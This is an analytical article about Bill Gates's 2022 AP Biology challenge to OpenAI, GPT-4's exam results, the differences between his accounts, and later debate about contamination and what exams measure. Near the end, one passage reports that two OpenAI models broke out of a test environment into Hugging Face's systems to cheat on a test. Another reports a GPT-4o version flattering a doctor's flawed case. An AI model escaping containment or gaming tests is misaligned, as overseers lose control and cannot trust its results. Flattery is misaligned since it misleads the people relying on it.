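# Bill Gates's AP Biology challenge to OpenAI and GPT-4's result in 2022

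## What Gates asked for and what OpenAI showed him

In mid-2022, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build an AI system that could do well on the Advanced Placement (AP) Biology exam, which American high-school students take at the end of a college-level course. He expected this to take two or three years. About three months later, at his house, OpenAI's staff gave an AP Biology exam to an early version of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. It answered 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones, and an outside marker gave it a 5, the top mark. *The Age of AI has Begun*, an essay Gates published on 21 March 2023, is the best-known account. He has retold the story several times since, and some details have changed.

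### The models and the exam

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. Nobody types in the facts of biology, but a question followed by its correct answer is also text, so a model that predicts well enough can answer questions and write explanations and essays. Gates found this a strange way to store knowledge. In a 2025 conversation for the Microsoft Research podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled that he had expected machine knowledge to come from an explicit encoding scheme, not as a by-product of statistical training.

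In early 2022 OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3, released in 2020. It wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, answered a fair share of factual questions and could pick up a simple task from a few examples. It was also poor at arithmetic, made things up and tended to lose track of arguments with several steps. Gates's doubts in 2022 were fairly ordinary for someone who had looked at the technology. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, told the same podcast that GPT-3 had seemed to him to parrot the web, nicely but without real intelligence. Sal Khan, who founded the online-teaching non-profit Khan Academy, thought GPT-3 was "cool" but could not see what his organisation would do with it, as he told Gates in *Sal Khan* (2023), an episode of Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates.

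The College Board, the American non-profit that runs the AP programme, splits the biology exam into two ninety-minute halves of equal weight. The first half has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a candidate guessing at random would get about 15 right. The second has six free-response questions, two long and four short, which candidates answer in their own words; one of the long ones asks them to draw a graph. Teachers and college staff mark these answers against a rubric that gives a point for each required element. The Board combines the scores from both halves and converts the total into a mark from 1 to 5. In May 2022 about two thirds of candidates got at least a 3, which is commonly considered a pass, and about 15 percent got a 5.

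Many questions in both halves of the exam describe an experiment and ask what the results show or what would happen if part of the system changed. Gates chose the subject because, as he wrote in the essay, the exam requires critical thinking about biology and not just reciting facts.

### Gates, Microsoft and OpenAI

Gates had been meeting with OpenAI's team since 2016, soon after the company's founding. On those early visits he saw GPT-2 (the predecessor of GPT-3), a robot arm that was supposed to match human dexterity, and a system that played the video game Dota. In the essay he says he was impressed by the company's steady progress.

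Gates also had a stake in OpenAI's success through Microsoft, which he founded with Paul Allen in 1975. He left its board in March 2020 but continued to advise its leaders and hold shares. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, so by the summer of 2022 it already depended on OpenAI's models to some extent. In January 2023, four months after the demonstration and two months before the essay, it announced a much larger investment. By July, Fortune (2023) put the total at $13 billion. Gates was also close to the partnership itself. The host of Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think* introduced him as someone on its "front lines", and Gates told Khan that they had both had early access to the new model through Microsoft and OpenAI.

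Gates, OpenAI and its biggest investor, Microsoft, all stood to gain from a result that people would talk about, though this does not in itself make the score doubtful. The only outsider involved was the marker, whom Gates does not name.

### From June to September 2022

The fullest chronology comes from the conversation with Khan, which aired on 10 August 2023. Gates recalled that in June 2022 OpenAI's people "kept showing me this thing", and that he told them it was "kind of an idiot savant" and not practical. He suggested they try the AP Biology exam, and said he would ignore the model until it could get a 5. He thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria, two of the diseases his foundation spends money on.

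The essay adds the condition that the system be "capable of answering questions that it hasn't been specifically trained for". This could mean no training on the exam's own questions, or no special preparation for the exam at all. GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*, a news report on the essay, follows the looser reading and describes a model that had no training on the questions in the test. The difference matters because OpenAI did prepare with biology in mind, asking Khan Academy for its AP Biology questions to use in evaluation or training. The looser reading allows practice questions as long as they don't include the exam's own, while the stricter reading rules them out. Gates has not said which he meant, but in the essay he says he told OpenAI to "train" a system to pass the exam, which fits the looser reading better.

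Gates hoped to learn whether a model could take in biological knowledge and store it in a form it could use, and a 5 would persuade him that it had. In the 2025 conversation, he described a person who reads a biology book and can then use that knowledge both to pass a test and to create new medicines. Even at the stage of GPT-3, he had not expected OpenAI's language models to show that ability. He told the Next Big Idea Club that machine learning had matched human vision and speech recognition, but that for years no program had been any good at reading and representing knowledge as people do.

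In late August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, told Gates they had something to show him. In early September they came to a dinner at his house with about thirty people present. OpenAI's team gave the model the 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right. The guests seem to have checked the answers as they went along, because Gates remembers that when the model gave a wrong answer, they at first assumed the mistake was theirs. The model then answered six open-ended questions from the exam. A full AP Biology exam has 60 multiple-choice and six open-ended questions, so the model appears to have been given a complete exam, although Gates does not say which year's.

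An outside expert scored the test and gave GPT-4 a 5, which Gates compares to an A or A+ in a college course. He calls the written answers "outstanding", but the 5 alone doesn't establish that. Each half of the exam is worth 50 points out of 100, so GPT-4's 59 out of 60 on the multiple-choice half earned just over 49. The threshold for a 5 changes from year to year. If it were 75, GPT-4 would have needed only about 26 of the 50 points for written work. The 5 is therefore compatible with written answers anywhere from middling to excellent, and readers have to rely on Gates's judgment of their quality.

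After the exam, the group moved on from science and asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child. Gates thought its reply was thoughtful and probably better than most of the people in the room would have given. The essay does not quote the reply.

Bubeck's memory of the following weeks is consistent with this sequence. He had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this type could never reason, and he brought an example problem to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Gates interrupted to say that the OpenAI team had recently been at his house with a new model, and suggested they try the problem on it. The model was GPT-4, which Bubeck had not encountered before, and it solved the problem on the spot.

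### Where the accounts differ

Four of Gates's accounts of the challenge matter here. His essay came out on 21 March 2023, and Prakash (2023) covered it that day in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*. The same day, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, released an interview with Gates as an episode of Behind the Tech with Kevin Scott, titled *Bill Gates, Co-chair, Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (2023). The conversation with Khan followed in August, and the one for Microsoft Research two years later.

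Gates's accounts differ on what score he asked for. In the essay, he said he wanted a system that could "pass" the exam, but he told Khan, and said again in 2025, that he had asked for a 5. He may have simplified the request for general readers, or GPT-4's 5 may have coloured his memory of it. The difference hardly matters for judging the model, since a 5 meets either standard, but it matters more for judging Gates as a forecaster. If he expected a machine to need two or three years to barely pass, he had a much lower opinion of the technology than if he expected it to need that long to match the top 15 percent of candidates.

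Gates's mood at the June meeting is also uncertain. In the essay, he was so excited by OpenAI's work that he offered the challenge, but in the later version he gave Khan, the challenge was close to a brush-off. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) gives the later version some support from a third occasion, when Gates told Altman directly that he had watched the company's work develop and had been "very skeptical". The two versions need not conflict, since a person can admire a research group and still doubt its main product, but the essay shows little of the doubt expressed by "idiot savant".

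The evidence favours a delay of about three months between the challenge and the demonstration. In 2025 Gates said the demonstration came "about six months" after the challenge, which would put the challenge in March 2022 if the demonstration was in September. But the essay dates the challenge to mid-2022 and the Khan conversation to June, and both are recollections from about a year after the event, not three. A viewer's list of timestamps under the video of the Scott interview, Microsoft's *Bill Gates on AI and the rapidly evolving future of computing* (2023), gives weak support for the September date, placing GPT-4's unveiling outside OpenAI in August or September 2022. The same list describes the challenge as Gates's way of letting OpenAI get his attention, which is closer to the Khan version than to the essay.

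The accounts of the model's mistakes are easier to reconcile. The essay gives a score of 59 out of 60 but doesn't explain the one wrong answer. In 2025 Gates said that the model had answered "most of the questions" very well and that the one it got "totally wrong" exposed a weakness in mathematics. These could easily be the same error, since some AP Biology questions require a calculation, such as the expected ratios in a genetic cross. But "most" leaves open the possibility that other answers were partly wrong, perhaps among the written ones. Going by the viewer's timestamps, which list mathematics as GPT-4's greatest weakness, Gates was already discussing the problem in March 2023. It is less certain whether he connected it to the missed question then.

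Business Insider's *'The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life'* (2023) reported that Gates watched ChatGPT take the exam in August 2022. But in the podcast the article drew on, Gates said that Altman and Brockman messaged him in August and that the demonstration took place in September. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November, and the first version ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than the one shown at Gates's house.

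People other than Gates support parts of the story. OpenAI's staff told Khan that Gates had set them the biology challenge, and Khan, who was not sure whether to believe it, got Gates to confirm it on air. Bubeck independently remembers Gates mentioning the visit to his house, and remembers the strength of the model that came out of it. The two accounts from 2023 agree on the order of events, with a challenge around June and a demonstration around the start of September. But the 59 out of 60 and the marker's 5 trace back to Gates's essay, and the news reports that give these figures are repeating him.

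Neither Gates nor OpenAI has published the question paper, the model's answers or the marker's sheet, so the only accounts of the evening come from people who took part. A published record would clear up the wrong answer and the year of the paper. It would also show how the test handled graphs and diagrams. AP Biology papers contain many of both, and one of the long questions requires the candidate to draw a graph. Gates does not explain, in the essay or in the conversations with Khan and Microsoft Research, how OpenAI gave such questions to a model that worked in text, or how the marker scored a graph that the model could only describe.

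## Gates's view: the result marked a new age in computing

In his essay, Gates wrote that he knew he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface. In 2025 he told Microsoft Research that the dinner was when he realised "the age of cheap intelligence was at its beginning". A top mark in a school biology exam doesn't obviously support either statement, but Gates based both on what he thought the exam would measure.

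### Why a 5 in biology meant so much to him

Gates compared the models to a person who reads a biology book and can then use the knowledge, whether on a test or to make new medicines. He had found this ability missing in GPT-3, but concluded that GPT-4 had it when it scored a 5 on the AP Biology exam. The training was not specific to biology, so he had reason to expect the same ability in other subjects.

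The result's significance depends largely on the choice of subject, because biology questions can require both knowledge and reasoning. A question might describe a drug that stops an animal cell's mitochondria from using oxygen, and ask what will happen to the amount of lactate in the cell. The candidate has to know that mitochondria use oxygen to release most of the cell's energy, that a cell without this supply relies on fermentation, and that fermentation in animal cells produces lactate. A textbook contains all of these facts, quite possibly in different chapters, but the candidate has to combine them. A vocabulary quiz would have tested knowledge with hardly any reasoning, while a logic puzzle would have required hardly any knowledge. Gates's foundation also had practical uses for a machine that could combine the two in biology.

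Gates's case is stronger because he chose the test and the standard months before he saw the model, while he was still skeptical, whereas companies choose demonstrations that flatter their products. The model's answer about the sick child and its solution to Bubeck's problem also showed that it could do more than biology.

Gates was surprised by how GPT-4 had acquired its knowledge almost as much as by its score. Programmers had traditionally put knowledge into computers by writing it in a form the machine could process, such as a database entry or a logical rule ("all mammals have hearts"). This is slow, but anyone can open the finished system and find a given fact. A language model instead contains billions of numbers set by training, and a single fact may depend on a great many of them. Gates gave the example of a president's birthday, which the model can provide even though he could not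 say where it is stored. He thought it "a bit weird" to have solved how to store knowledge without understanding how it is encoded.

The surprise also counted against a view Gates had held. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he told Forbes in February 2023 that he had not believed OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, meaning rules and facts in a form like the one above, but that OpenAI had changed his mind. If he had been right, each new field would have needed a team to write out its contents, and machine intelligence would have stayed expensive. If statistical training is enough, adding a subject mostly takes more text and computing power, which is probably the best way to understand "cheap intelligence".

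By then Gates was willing to use the word "understand" about AI. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported that February, he said AI had until now been able to read and write but "could not understand the content". The boldest step in his reasoning is from exams to medicines. His imaginary reader can use what she has learned for both, but the evening at his house tested only exams.

### *The Age of AI has Begun*

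Gates's March 2023 essay opens with the two demonstrations that had struck him as revolutionary. The first was in 1980, when the programmer Charles Simonyi showed him a graphical user interface, which lets people work a computer through pictures on a screen instead of typed commands. The two men started brainstorming immediately, and Simonyi later joined Microsoft. Gates credits their thinking with helping to set the company's agenda for 15 years. The second demonstration was the OpenAI dinner. The comparison was partly a judgment that a company should rebuild its plans around such a technology after seeing it. Gates was also comparing two ways of controlling a computer, because he expected people eventually to write requests in plain English and do less pointing and clicking.

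Gates called AI as fundamental as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Fortune (2023) reported the day after the essay came out that he thought AI would transform society much faster than the PC had, because the industry was so much larger. Most of the people in the early software business could have fitted on a conference stage, while a huge part of a global industry was now turning to AI.

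Gates singled out jobs in sales, customer service and document handling, which involve decisions but little continuous learning. Companies already have many examples of good and bad work in these areas, which they use to train staff and could use to train a model. He also described a "personal agent" that would read its owner's email and help with scheduling and shopping. It was too expensive to build in 2023 but had become a realistic goal. Two months later he went further, predicting that people would stop visiting search sites and Amazon (Lev-Ram and Gordon, 2023, *Bill Gates says generative A.I. will free us from ever going to*).

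Gates wrote most about health and education. Five million children under five die each year, nearly all in poor countries, where many families never see a doctor. Gates thought AI could make health workers there more productive, help patients judge whether they need treatment, and speed up drug design. He admitted that computers had done less for education than people like him had hoped, but he expected software to transform teaching within five to ten years by adapting lessons to each pupil. He did not expect the market to deliver any of these benefits to the poor, and he wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for them.

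Gates wrote more briefly and calmly about the risks. He said that models made mistakes, that people could use them for harm, and that a machine might one day conclude that its interests differ from ours. He thought this last problem was "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. He used the term "strong" AI for a system that could do everything a human brain can and would probably set its own goals, and he put the key breakthrough anywhere from a decade to a century away. He wrote that none of the advances of the preceding months had brought strong AI substantially closer.

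Gates announced a new age in computing, but he saw no sign that GPT-4 could choose its own goals or act in the physical world. He had asked OpenAI for evidence about knowledge and thought he had received it. An exam could hardly have shown those other abilities.

### How four of his forecasts have turned out

Many of the predictions in the essay are too vague to check, but four of the forecasts Gates made in 2023 are specific enough to compare with what happened. His record on those four is mixed.

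Gates's most specific prediction was about errors. Models in early 2023 got mathematics problems wrong and misjudged context. A model asked for travel advice, for example, might recommend hotels that did not exist. Gates expected developers to have such faults "largely fixed in less than two years", so by March 2025. He was broadly right about mathematics. In a 2025 conversation he was already describing it as a weakness of "those early models", and by late 2026 it was one of the strengths of the leading models. Models continued to invent facts, however. Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, said in the same conversation that hallucinations were not fully solved, except in what he called closed systems. In August 2026 Gates himself still gave the mistakes of AI models as a reason why people underestimate them, and wrote that researchers were fixing the problem quickly. "Largely fixed"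 is a loose phrase, but researchers were still working on the problem three and a half years after his prediction, so they had missed his two-year deadline.

Gates extended that deadline within months. In October 2023 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that AI software would become cheaper and more reliable over the next two to five years. He put the cost of a query at about three cents, down from ten, according to BizPac Review (2023), which printed parts of the interview in translation. According to The Decoder, he thought better reliability would make generative AI usable for drug development and health advice. The five years don't end until October 2028, but there is already some evidence from medicine. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that automatic note-taking in doctors' appointments, which had sounded "borderline dangerous" two years earlier, was mostly working and in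 use in many places. He also cited a study of diagnosis in which doctors alone were right about 75 percent of the time, ChatGPT alone 90 percent, and doctors using ChatGPT only 80 percent.

Those last figures suggest that the AI's ability had outpaced people's skill in using it. Gates had allowed for something like this in the essay, warning that health care would adopt AI more slowly than other fields because of the need for testing and regulation. He was still impatient with the delay. In 2025 he said he didn't understand why more doctors were not using AI in appointments, and in August 2026 he told Axios that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026).

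In the Handelsblatt interview, Gates also made his least successful forecast, suggesting that GPT technology had reached a plateau and that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4. The interview appeared in German, and the English accounts differ in emphasis. BizPac Review quotes him as saying "We have reached a plateau", while The Decoder reports him saying there were many reasons to believe so. The Decoder adds that he admitted he could be wrong and said that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, expected a significant improvement.

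Many users were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Woznicki, in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*, treated their reaction as a vindication of Gates. Their disappointment is weak support for his forecast of a plateau, because OpenAI had promised a revolution, and a product can fall short of its publicity and still be far better than the GPT-4 of 2023. Gates himself no longer spoke as if AI had reached a plateau. Fortune (2025) reported at the beginning of that month that he had told CNN AI was "improving at a rate that surprises me". As a forecast about AI in general, the plateau was wrong. It could be read more charitably as a claim that the methods behind GPT-4 were running out, with progress continuing because researchers found new ones, such as training models to check their own work, but nothing in the English reports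 indicates that Gates meant anything so narrow.

Gates's fourth forecast, made in 2023, was that AI would free workers for "things that software never will" do, such as teaching, caring for patients and supporting the elderly. People still do these jobs in late 2026, so the forecast has not been proved wrong, but Gates no longer believes the "never". He now wants society to declare some work "Human Reserved", which would be a rule that people make and enforce rather than a limit of the technology. For example, he sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't tell a patient that a disease is incurable, but he thinks it shouldn't.

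### How the comparison with the personal computer changed

For a while after the essay, Gates relied even more on history. In July 2023, he compared AI's likely effect on education to that of the pocket calculator and wrote that "we can learn from what's worked in the past" (Fortune, 2023). He expected the future to be neither as grim as some people thought nor as rosy as others did.

Gates's tone had changed by January 2026, when he wrote in his annual letter that AI would change society more than anything else humans have created (Pringle, 2026). He could already see its effect on the job market, expected that effect to grow over the next five years, and asked governments to use 2026 to prepare.

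Gates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that technology had truly stunned him three times: in 1980, at the OpenAI dinner in 2022, and in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. An outside expert had marked the biology answers, but Gates could judge Claude Code himself because programming is the subject he knows best. He found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am". According to TechSpot, the experience made him rethink how quickly AI could displace skilled workers.

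On 26 August 2026 Gates published a long essay under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here", which his website also lists as *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). An abridged version, *Guest essay*, contains his argument against historical analogies. He argues that American workers' move from farms to offices, which optimists often cite, took several generations and that the new jobs needed human cognition. AI can substitute for cognition itself, so a machine may also be able to do the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to. Entry- and mid-level jobs are most at risk, and most of the new jobs will need skills that take years to learn. He writes that AI might not push American unemployment as high as it was in 1933, when it reached about 25 percent, but that the lost jobs will not come back with the next economic recovery.

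Gates followed in early December with *My open letter to Congress about AI*, addressed to the members of the Congress that begins in January 2027. He rejects the argument that AI will affect society as personal computers and the internet did, calling the analogy "totally misleading". He writes that AI is the first technology that can think like a human. He expects it will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with no limit to how much better it can become.

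The 2023 essay and the 2026 letter use the comparison with earlier inventions for different purposes, which makes Gates's position seem to have reversed more than it has. In the essay, he was telling readers who might take ChatGPT for a toy that AI belonged with the biggest inventions of their lifetimes, and he already expected it to move faster than they had. In the letter, he attacks people who use the same inventions to argue that change will be "neither radical nor rapid", a view he never held. The letter does contradict his July 2023 text, in which he discussed calculators and was confident that past solutions would work again.

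Gates's expectations about work have changed most. In the 2023 essay, he expected rising productivity to free people for other useful jobs, with some help from government. In the letter, according to Marsano (2026) in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, he expects that "many jobs will disappear, some permanently". He concedes that the effect is still relatively small, so he is asking Congress to act mainly on a forecast. He wants it to track job losses, pay for retraining and consider tax changes that favour hiring people. He had already proposed taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to measure the use of a model. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told ABC News that Gates had "the diagnosis right, but the prescription wrong, at least in some places". Etzioni could accept a tax on robots that replace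 workers, but he compared taxing tokens to taxing the keystrokes on a typewriter, Good Morning America reported.

Gates has also become more concerned about controlling AI. In the August essay he wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". He gave no example, but Fortune (2026) cited one from the month before, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI thought the models had been fixated on a narrow testing goal, which falls well short of the independent purposes Gates associated with strong AI in 2023. He nevertheless wants Congress to require safety tests for powerful models and reports of serious incidents. *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) quotes a passage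 of the letter in which he wrote that he had always wanted technology to go "as fast as possible", but that with AI "my feelings are different".

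## Whether a top exam mark shows understanding of biology

Gates took the 5 as evidence that GPT-4 had learned biology and could reason with it. A skeptic can accept the score but doubt that conclusion, because the model may have remembered answers it could not have worked out, or because an exam written for people may measure something different in a machine.

### Khan Academy's practice questions

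OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on text from the public web, where biology questions and their answers are easy to find. If a test question appears in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may answer it correctly from memory.

A more specific worry about Gates's challenge is that GPT-4 may have been trained on AP Biology questions. On *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, Khan recalled OpenAI's staff saying they wanted to make their next model "really good at AP Biology". They asked whether they could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions "to either evaluate or train" it, and suggested that he might get access to the model in return. *Brave New Words* (Khan, 2024) mentions only evaluation. According to the book, OpenAI needed to show that GPT-4 could reason and think critically, and wanted to test it on college-level biology questions, of which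 Khan Academy had thousands.

If OpenAI used the questions only for evaluation, it kept to Gates's condition about specific training. If it trained on them, it broke the condition on the stricter reading, but on the looser reading it did so only if Khan Academy's library overlapped with the exam paper used at Gates's house. Khan's phrase describes what OpenAI asked for, and neither he nor OpenAI has said publicly what the company then did with the questions.

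Khan remembered that OpenAI was "a couple of weeks away from having the first training" of the model when it contacted him, and that he saw the model working about two weeks later. The main training run was therefore probably close to its end, which left little opportunity to add his questions. OpenAI could still have used them in the shorter rounds of training that followed.

Training a model specifically for this exam would have made a 5 weaker evidence that it could apply what it had learned from general reading, even though a student who works through thousands of practice questions isn't cheating.

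The demonstration that Khan saw has a similar weakness. Altman and Brockman began with a multiple-choice question from the College Board's website, so it could easily have been in GPT-4's training data. At Khan's request, GPT-4 then explained its answer and why each of the other options was wrong, and wrote ten new questions, which he thought were all pretty good. Study guides contain explanations too, but it is harder to explain all of this by a memorised answer key.

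### OpenAI's published test

Nobody outside the dinner can check what happened there, but OpenAI tested later versions of GPT-4 on AP Biology and described its method in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 again got a 5. OpenAI wrote that it had done "no specific training" for any of the exams it used, but readers can't verify this because the company gave almost no details of the training data. It did disclose adding practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks to GPT-4's training. It disclosed no similar addition for biology, which is weak evidence that it made none.

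For the multiple-choice half of its exams, OpenAI used official past papers or practice papers from study guides it had bought. Each prompt began with several worked examples from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI adjusted this procedure on one AP Biology exam, then ran a second, held-out exam once for the final score, so it couldn't try many prompts on the same paper and report the best result. It could still learn from the first exam what worked for AP Biology questions, as students do with practice papers.

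The free-response questions came from the 2022 exam. OpenAI gave the model each question once, with a simple instruction, and its own staff marked the biology answers against the official rubric. It hired outside markers only for exams with formal essays. The marking in this published test was therefore less independent than in the one at Gates's house, where an outside expert did it.

GPT-4 got 58 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right, or 96.7 percent, and earned 29 of the 34 free-response points. OpenAI also gave the multiple-choice questions to an earlier version of the model, before it was fine-tuned on human feedback to give answers people prefer. That version got 59 right, or 98.3 percent. The one-question difference is too small to matter, but if OpenAI used Khan Academy's questions only in fine-tuning, they cannot explain the earlier version's score.

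OpenAI placed GPT-4 between the 85th and 100th percentiles of candidates. That range only restates its score of 5, because 15 percent of students got a 5 in 2022. In 2021 the share was 7 percent (College Board, *AP Biology Exam*, 2021), so a 5 would have put GPT-4 above the 93rd percentile. By 2025 it was 18.8 percent (College Board, *AP Biology Student Score Distributions*, 2025). *The Decline and Fall of Rigor in Advanced Placement* (Moscatiello, 2026) argues that AP exams in general have become easier over the past two decades, which the College Board denies. Either way, the percentile is a poor guide to how much biology GPT-4 knew, and the raw points are more informative.

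### How much of the score could be memory

To look for contamination, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for them in the training text. If it found any of them, it counted the question as contaminated. In AP Biology, this flagged one multiple-choice question and no free-response questions, which OpenAI reported as 1 percent of the exam. Leaving out that question barely changed the score.

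Fifty characters without spaces is around ten words, so the check finds copied text but misses most paraphrases. If the exam had a problem about a pea plant cross with 400 offspring, and the training data had the same problem about fruit flies with 320, a model could reuse the solution, but the strings would probably not match. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match, and that it had not checked the data used for fine-tuning on human feedback. The check can also give false positives because it ignores the answers. It flagged 92 percent of the AP English Literature exam, probably because such exams reprint passages from published books, yet GPT-4 scored only a 2.

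Soon after GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the check "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They pointed out that researchers could instead have compared questions by meaning, although someone would then have to decide how similar two questions must be to count as a match.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory came from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Most of GPT-4's training data dates from before September 2021. Horace He had found that the model solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor looked more closely at 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it supplied a link to the contest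 where the problem had appeared. It must have memorised the link, because it had no internet access.

If GPT-4 had passed AP Biology in the same way, its score should have dropped sharply on new questions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there was no clean way to run that comparison outside programming, but OpenAI's use of the 2022 free-response questions comes close. Students sat that exam about eight months after most of the training data ended, and GPT-4 earned 29 of the 34 points (85 percent) on those questions. This evidence has gaps, because the training data contained a small amount of later text, OpenAI did the marking, and new AP questions resemble old ones. Still, it is hard to explain that score as recall of particular answers.

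### What an exam for people measures in a machine

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that "memorization is a spectrum", a point that would hold even if no exam question had leaked. A model that has read a huge number of exam questions will have seen something close to almost any new one, and can answer it with much shallower reasoning than a student needs. They also cited the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to language models, meaning that the scores don't track the quality the tests are supposed to measure. Unlike a model, a student who gets a 5 in AP Biology has usually spent a year in a classroom and done some laboratory work, so a college can assume a good deal about the student that the exam doesn't test.

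GPT-4's other results support this. In the semifinal of the 2020 USA Biology Olympiad, a contest for the country's strongest high-school biologists, it scored 87 out of 150, which put it in the top 1 percent of contestants. But it got a 2, below the usual pass mark, on both AP English exams. A teenager who did that well in a biology olympiad would be unlikely to fail both English exams, as GPT-4 did. Its mark in one subject is therefore not enough to infer its abilities in others.

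As evidence about biology alone, the olympiad result is more favourable to Gates because the contest is much harder than AP Biology. OpenAI also gave the olympiad exam to a version of GPT-4 from December 2022, only about three months after the dinner. OpenAI's contamination check flagged 3 percent of the questions, though a public exam from 2020 is more open to undetected copying than one from 2022.

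University exams are a better test of both objections, since study guides rarely reproduce them. In spring 2023 researchers gave GPT-4 the final exams of nine graduate courses in the biomedical sciences, and they reported the results in a 2024 paper. The courses' instructors marked the answers, and for seven of the exams they didn't know which answers were GPT-4's. GPT-4 matched or beat the student average in seven of the nine exams and outscored every student in four. The classes had only two to eight students, which makes outscoring all of them less impressive. But most of the questions required written answers that combined background knowledge with critical thinking, and GPT-4 did well on both short answers and essays.

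GPT-4 did much worse on an advanced genetics exam that relied on figures with simulated data and on drawings. Its two sets of answers scored about 42 and 45 percent, against a student average of 79. It did nearly as well as the students on a virology exam that also had many figures, but those figures came from published papers and some had long captions. Two exams are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are consistent with a model that reasons well about biology covered in its training data and less well about new data.

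The researchers had to describe every figure in words, because the public version of GPT-4 did not yet accept images. OpenAI did the same for the free-response questions in its own test. For the multiple-choice questions, it gave one version of GPT-4 the images and another only a marker where each image would have been, and both got a 5 overall. Describing a figure can make a question easier by doing part of the candidate's work. In one question from College Board's *AP Biology Practice Exam* (2013), students see two graphs of the light that different pigments absorb and must pick the one for chlorophyll. They have to read off the wavelengths and notice that one pigment absorbs red and blue light. A transcriber who writes "peaks in the blue and the red" has already done this for them. A vague description can also make a question harder by leaving out something a student would see at a glance,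 which may have hurt GPT-4 in genetics.

Exams also put little pressure on a model to admit ignorance. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4 to describe a figure from a 2016 paper on HIV. It declined in 15 of 25 attempts, and in the other ten it described in detail a figure that did not exist. A biologist who believed one of these descriptions could waste weeks, while a similar error in an exam might lose a point.

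Bubeck came to share some of these doubts. In 2025 he told Microsoft Research that the US medical licensing exam was a great test of human beings but "not a great test to give to an AI", because its questions are not the right ones. Lee, who was interviewing him, said that he instead gives a model an imaginary patient and his own list of possible diagnoses, with one technical error and one omission. Good models could follow the case by then, but they had difficulty correcting him. A recent version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had since withdrawn, had praised his creativity. Multiple-choice exams cannot detect this fault, because the candidate never has to contradict anyone.

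People still use exams partly because they are easy to mark. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, observed that most standard tests of language models measure abilities that few people use, such as answering complex scientific questions, while more useful abilities are often the hardest to measure. Gates had a better reason than convenience for choosing biology, but the criticism applies to how much he concluded from one exam.

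### How many written points a 5 requires

GPT-4's 59 correct answers at Gates's house left it some room for weak written work, though how much depends on how points convert to marks. Random House's *How To Score Practice Test 1*, from an AP Biology study guide, gives a conversion for the current format. The candidate multiplies correct multiple-choice answers by 0.57 and adds the free-response score, which is out of 34. A rounded total of 57 or more earns a 5.

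The 59 correct answers are worth 59 × 0.57 = 33.63 points. Adding 23 free-response points gives 56.63, which rounds up to 57 and earns a 5, while one point fewer rounds to 56 and earns a 4. GPT-4 therefore needed 23 of the 34 free-response points, or about two thirds. Each of the two long questions is worth nine points, so it could have scored nothing on the one that requires a graph, lost two more points elsewhere, and still got a 5.

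The threshold was lower in the College Board's official worksheet for the 2013 exam, which had a different mix of questions. Scaled to the present format, it would be about 19 points. College Board's *AP Biology Digital Exam Practice Scoring Materials* (2021) warns students that thresholds vary between exams, so neither figure necessarily applies to the paper OpenAI used.

OpenAI's published result leaves less doubt about the written answers. Its 58 correct multiple-choice answers and 29 written points come to 62 on the study guide's scale, comfortably above the threshold. The later model's written answers were good by the rubric's standard, and the September version's may well have been too.

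### From passing exams to making medicines

Gates's other criterion, that a model be able to use its knowledge "to create new medicines", is far more demanding than an exam. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has an answer the examiner knows. Someone looking for a drug has to decide which facts matter, and may spend years on an idea before finding out it was wrong.

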